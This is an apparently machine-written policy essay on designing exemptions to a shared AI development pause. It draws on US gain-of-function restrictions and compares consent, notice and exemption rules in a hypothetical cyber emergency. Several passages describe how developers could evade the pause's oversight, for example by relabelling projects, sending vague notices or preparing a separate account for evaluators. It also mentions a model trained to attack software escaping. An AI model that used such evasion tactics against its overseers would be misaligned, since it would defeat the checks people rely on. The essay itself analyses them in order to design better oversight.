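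In 2025 President Trump ordered the NIH and other agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research". The pause stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The pause also halted some antibody work that had no direct connection with a pathogen. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. In September 2026 the 40 projects were still on hold.

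A permanent policy followed in July 2026. It ends federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or helps it evade the immune system. The policy can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Research that only might produce a prohibited result can still get funding after review by an independent board. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years.

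The American Society for Microbiology warns that the US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy states that it does not ban the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the breadth of the rules because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

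Nobody has yet measured the effect on preparedness. The restrictions reach well beyond likely pandemic viruses, since they stopped the tuberculosis and antibody projects, but it is unclear whether this will delay any treatment. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. That would be harder to detect, because a count of stopped projects leaves out researchers who never apply for a grant.

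### What carries over to AI

The 2014 pause applied to defensive work because officials defined the danger too broadly. Their definition covered making a virus "more harmful in any mammal", including the mice that researchers needed for testing drugs. A ban on training that improves a model's hacking skills would similarly cover training a model to find flaws so that defenders can fix them. Alaga and Schuett's rule on "similar" models has the same weakness. In 2017, HHS improved its definition by naming the result it feared, a virus that spreads easily and kills many people. AI developers could also define a pause by what a model could do to the public.

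Defensive work can still be dangerous, however. Inglesby criticised the 2017 rules for automatically exempting surveillance work, because a new pandemic strain is equally dangerous whatever the reason for making it. A model trained to attack software to help defenders could also escape or be obtained by people who would misuse it, so exemptions in an AI pause would need limits too.

The exemption procedure also has to work from the first day, with a named official, a deadline and a list of activities that can continue without a request. In 2014 the clause was there from the start, but the government didn't explain how to apply until the following month, and the first approvals took two months. An approval on that timetable would have arrived shortly before the PHP fix was ready and weeks after the print-server attack.

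American virologists had to persuade only their own government, which paid for the research and did not compete with them, whereas a developer under a shared AI pause might have to ask its rivals for permission.

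## Which rules would let developers slow down and still respond?

A shared pause has to let a developer use or repair a model within hours, without giving every developer an excuse to carry on as before. How often these aims conflict depends first on what the pause covers, because developers need no exception for work the pause doesn't restrict.

### Limiting only the next model

The simplest rule restricts work on stronger models and leaves everyone free to run, test and repair those already in service. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes is close to this, because it forbids only using a new model to build its successors. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait keeps AI building AI from becoming a runaway loop and gives people time to study a new model. The PHP repair supports leaving existing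 models unrestricted.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a different rule, a minimum gap between one company's frontier releases. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of 12 or 24 weeks. The first six gaps would add up to 42 weeks. Patches and minor updates would not count, and companies could shorten the gaps again in an emergency or if a rival broke the agreement. The rule is easy to verify because anyone can check a release date. But it does not restrict what a company does with an unreleased model, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

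The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), would bar the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. Defenders would then always have the best tool. Howard says the frontier would by definition stop advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one, so the rule would at most slow its advance. Howard would rather not slow AI research at all.

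A company can get around a limit on its next model by improving its current one, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The rule therefore has to define when a heavily retrained model counts as new. It also assumes that existing models are safe enough to use, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty. That assumption is already doubtful for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" before releasing it with safeguards.

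### Why exemptions leak

Most plans also exempt safety work, and defenders would want an exemption for security work. Both exemptions are hard to keep narrow. Suppose a company trains a model to find memory errors in software so that maintainers can repair them. The training rewards the model for reading large programs, forming and testing guesses, and persisting for hours. Attackers need the same abilities, and so do people writing software to train the next model. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so a Claude that was better at finding bugs would probably also speed up Anthropic's research and advance the frontier, even if the company didn't intend to cheat.

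Some of the gain comes from the good training data the work produces. A new model that searches code for flaws generates transcripts, working exploits and a record of which guesses were right. Even a company that trained nothing during the pause could use this data to start its next model with an advantage.

A company that intends to cheat can relabel its projects. When Anthropic moved staff to safety work in November, outsiders could not easily tell whether the staff's work had changed or only their job titles.

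A simple formula shows how much an exemption can cost. Suppose exempt work takes up a share *e* of the company's usual research effort, and each hour of it adds *y* times as much capability as an hour of ordinary research. A pause of *T* days then delays the frontier by only

*T* × (1 − *e* × *y*) days

If a company moves its whole effort into exempt work that advances capability half as fast as ordinary research, a 90-day pause delays capability progress by 45 days. If the exempt work advances capability only a tenth as fast, the delay is 81 days. Limiting exempt work to 10% of the company's effort ensures a delay of at least 81 days, as long as exempt work adds no more capability per hour than ordinary research.

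An exemption can also be too narrow. If it covered only alignment tests, a company that discovered attackers had found a way around its safeguards would not be allowed to retrain the model to resist them. The American pause on virus research in 2014 similarly held up the MERS studies in mice.

### Where to draw the line

An exemption can depend on the purpose of the work, but also on things that are easier to observe.

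| Basis of the exemption | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic's exemption for safety work | Companies can relabel projects |
| Method | The draft treaty's list of approved techniques | A new kind of attack may need a technique that is not on the list |
| Size | Free training below 10²² operations in the draft treaty | Many small runs add up |
| Measured result | Alaga and Schuett's cap on capability gains | The company knows the result only after training, and tests can miss abilities |
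| Use of the results | A ban on training the next model with data from exempt work | Staff remember what they learned |
| Budget | A fixed share of research computing power | A long emergency uses it up |

Purpose is the weakest basis for exempting work from a pause, because nobody can inspect a motive. A fixed budget of computing power for exempt research is stronger, because nobody has to judge whether the work is defensive. With a budget of 5% over a 90-day pause, a company could devote all its research computing power to an emergency for four and a half days. If it used the whole budget for ordinary capability research instead, it would in effect shorten the pause by about as much. Companies would probably use the budget every time, so the parties should make the pause slightly longer to compensate. They could also forbid the use of data from exempt work in the next model, which would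 block the most direct way for that work to improve it.

Many repairs don't need an exemption. A company can change a model's instructions, block certain requests or put a separate classifier in front of it without altering the model itself. The research limits that Scher and colleagues propose don't cover methods such as prompting, which do not change a model's parameters. A pause that freely allowed such measures would lead to fewer disputed cases.

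### Who could decide, and how fast

A company can classify its own work in minutes, but it has an interest in the answer. A government agency is more neutral but may lack the staff to answer quickly. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American centre for AI standards receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. An official who can grant exceptions quickly could favour one company over another. Publishing the decisions afterwards would help deter this.

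Parties can save the most time by deciding before an emergency which work to allow. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would approve a set of small changes to a training run in advance, and the developer would only have to report the ones it made. The technical body could also give some kinds of work a presumption of approval. Companies under a shared pause could approve routine repairs in advance too, such as fine-tuning a model to resist a new way of getting past its safeguards.

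Embedded evaluators could decide whether to grant exceptions in cases that nobody foresaw. They already work inside the company, and Amodei says in The Indian Express that they can check its practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He wants them to verify commitments and report incidents, not to grant exceptions, but this would be a small extension of their role. An evaluator could confirm within hours that an emergency was real and that the company was using its model as it claimed. Rivals would learn what the evaluator found without learning about the flaw.

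The referee would have to see everything relevant, but companies have not yet given evaluators the full access an employee has. Thezvi also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another for its own use. A company could likewise prepare a separate version of events for its evaluators. Evaluators paid by the company may hesitate to refuse a request for an exception, and anyone who approves one has a reason to overlook its abuse. Evaluators from a different organisation should therefore review each exception within days, with all the parties or a government paying these reviewers.

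### Notice instead of consent

Under a notice rule, the developer tells the other parties what it is about to do and starts at once, so no rival can delay the response by staying silent. Most arms control treaties similarly leave emergency decisions to each government, but the treaties work best where other governments can see what that government does next.

Checks on AI would mostly have to come afterwards. Scher describes a method in which the owner of a data centre declares what its chips computed and provides enough information for someone else to repeat a small part of the computation. If the results match, the rest of the declaration is probably true. The method is still in early research. It could confirm which computations a company ran but not what its staff had learned from them.

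A company could abuse a notice rule by sending vague notices, or so many that nobody has time to check them. The parties could limit the number of notices per pause and require a full account within a few days. Details of an unfixed flaw should go only to the evaluators at first, to avoid leaks like those before the PHP fix.

### Approving defenders in advance

Glasswing and Daybreak already give selected defenders access to restricted models. Before a pause begins, the parties could agree which defenders may use a new model and for what purposes. The model would stay on the developer's servers, so the developer could log every request. Being approved in advance would have helped Hugging Face in July.

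During a pause, a company could in effect launch its product by calling its best customers defenders and giving them a model that its rivals had agreed to withhold. Glasswing grew quickly, and Anthropic charged for use of the model beyond the free credits. Capping the price at the cost of running the model would remove much of the incentive. The list of defenders should also reserve places for hospitals, small firms and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, since they have the fewest alternatives.

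### Exceptions that expire

An end date, such as the 30 days that Scher and colleagues set for emergency changes to their treaty's limits, is useful only if renewal is difficult, as Egypt's monthly renewals in Sinai showed. Each renewal could require more votes than the one before.

Under another rule, a company that used a new model for seven days in an emergency would have to wait seven days longer before using the model to build its successor. A company that did forbidden research during those seven days would gain almost nothing, because the extra wait would cancel out any progress it made. But an honest company would also lose a week for helping others, and might decide not to help. The parties could waive the extra wait if evaluators confirmed that the emergency was real and that the company had kept to its stated purpose.

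### Staying ready to resume

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the United States should prepare for a slowdown before it knows whether it will need one, through policies that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer still signed July's staff statement, reasoning that a planned approach is better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The same reasoning applies to departing from a pause. A company can prepare to do so by reserving chips and rehearsing a retraining while evaluators watch.

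These preparations also help a company that wants to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues discuss a similar problem with data centres. A country that abandons the treaty could build a dangerous model quickly if the chips survive, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. The draft treaty compromises by keeping the chips under inspection.

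A reserve of chips can be large enough to repair existing models but too small to train a new frontier model during a pause of a few months. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips at their full rated speed would take about 28 hours to perform 10²³ operations, which is enough for a large retraining. They would need about 117 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. A company that broke a 90-day pause by starting the larger run on the first day could not finish it before the pause ended if it used only this reserve. Inspectors would still have to make sure that it used no other chips.

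### Day 20 of a 90-day wait

The following example uses assumed figures to compare four rules. Six companies have agreed that nobody will use a new frontier model for anything except safety tests until 90 days after its training ends. This agreement is stricter than Amodei's wait, which would allow security work from the first day. On day 20, a critical flaw in widely used software becomes public. The best tool for finding related flaws is a model that one of the companies is holding back.

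Approval takes as long as in the earlier six-party example, about two and a half days on average if all six must agree and just under a day if four must. The search takes ten hours, about as long as Searchlight Cyber needed to find its WordPress flaw. A notice is valid for seven days.

| Rule | Average time until the search ends | Chance that it ends within two days | Scope for cheating | Effect on trust |
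|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six must agree | 69 hours | 25% | Little for the applicant, but any rival can stall | Nobody suspects secret use, but a refusal causes resentment |
| Four of six must agree | 33 hours | 89% | Four companies could excuse one another | The outvoted companies may feel cheated |
| Notice | 10 hours | Certain | Up to seven days of forbidden research, or 8% of the wait | Grows if checks confirm the notices |
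| Standing exemption for defence | 10 hours | Certain | Up to the full 90 days | Rivals cannot tell why a model is in use |

Two days is a realistic deadline. Attackers were exploiting the WordPress flaw less than two days after its patch came out, and the attack on print-management servers began four days after the public warning. Unanimity would usually be fast enough for the second case but not for the first. If one rival never answered, the model would remain unavailable for the remaining 70 days of the wait. The search is also only the first step in a repair. If the repair took as long as PHP's 71 days, two days would matter less. But here the first flaw is already public, so attackers are probably looking for related ones too.

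The consent rules also require the applicant to explain its request to its competitors, who would each learn which software it wanted to search and therefore where unrepaired flaws might be.

The notice rule and the standing exemption let a company respond equally fast, but the exemption gives it cover even before there is an emergency. Under the notice rule, rivals know when the seven days began and what to check. The rule needs a firm duty to notify, because companies do not always promptly volunteer this information, as OpenAI's late disclosure in October showed.

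For this emergency, the best of the four rules is notice with a short time limit and a check by evaluators. If the companies don't trust the evaluators, requiring four of the six to agree is a tolerable substitute, though it adds about a day. A different rule would be better if the company wanted to train a stronger model instead of using a finished one. The company can stop using a model after a week, but it can't undo what it learned from a training run, so the case for requiring consent is stronger.

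### What exists now for sharing warnings

Any rule that requires notice needs a way to deliver it. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a "bilateral communication channel" and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

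Before the summit, negotiators had discussed two uses for the hotline, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. One country could warn the other about a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or explain an action by an autonomous system that might look like an attack. The second use is close to what a shared pause would require, since a government could also explain that a sudden training run was an emergency repair. But the hotline would not give anyone permission to depart from a pause, and China suspects that a joint slowdown would hold back its developers.

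The two countries were still working on the channel in November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release as well. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the channel would be settled in the following days.

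A hotline can also fail when relations are worst. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Companies that depend on each other's warnings would therefore also need direct contacts between their security teams.

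Incident reporting laws would not fill the gap. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require a report only after harm is confirmed, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days to report. On day 20 of the example, nobody has been harmed yet, so these laws would probably not require a report. They are also designed to inform governments, not the rivals and defenders who could act on a warning.

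Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and would add data centres and IT providers. It does not yet cover government services, although an attack in November, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools, forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The government has promised to review whether to include them.

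Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under its four principles, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check developers' work, and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office gives no deadline for reporting incidents and does not mention a pause or exceptions to one. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could make the reporting duty more specific.

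American support is doubtful. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV. In Shenzhen, he rejected any "globalist" regulation. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham said AI-assisted cyberattacks in November outnumbered those in the previous six months combined, and conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.
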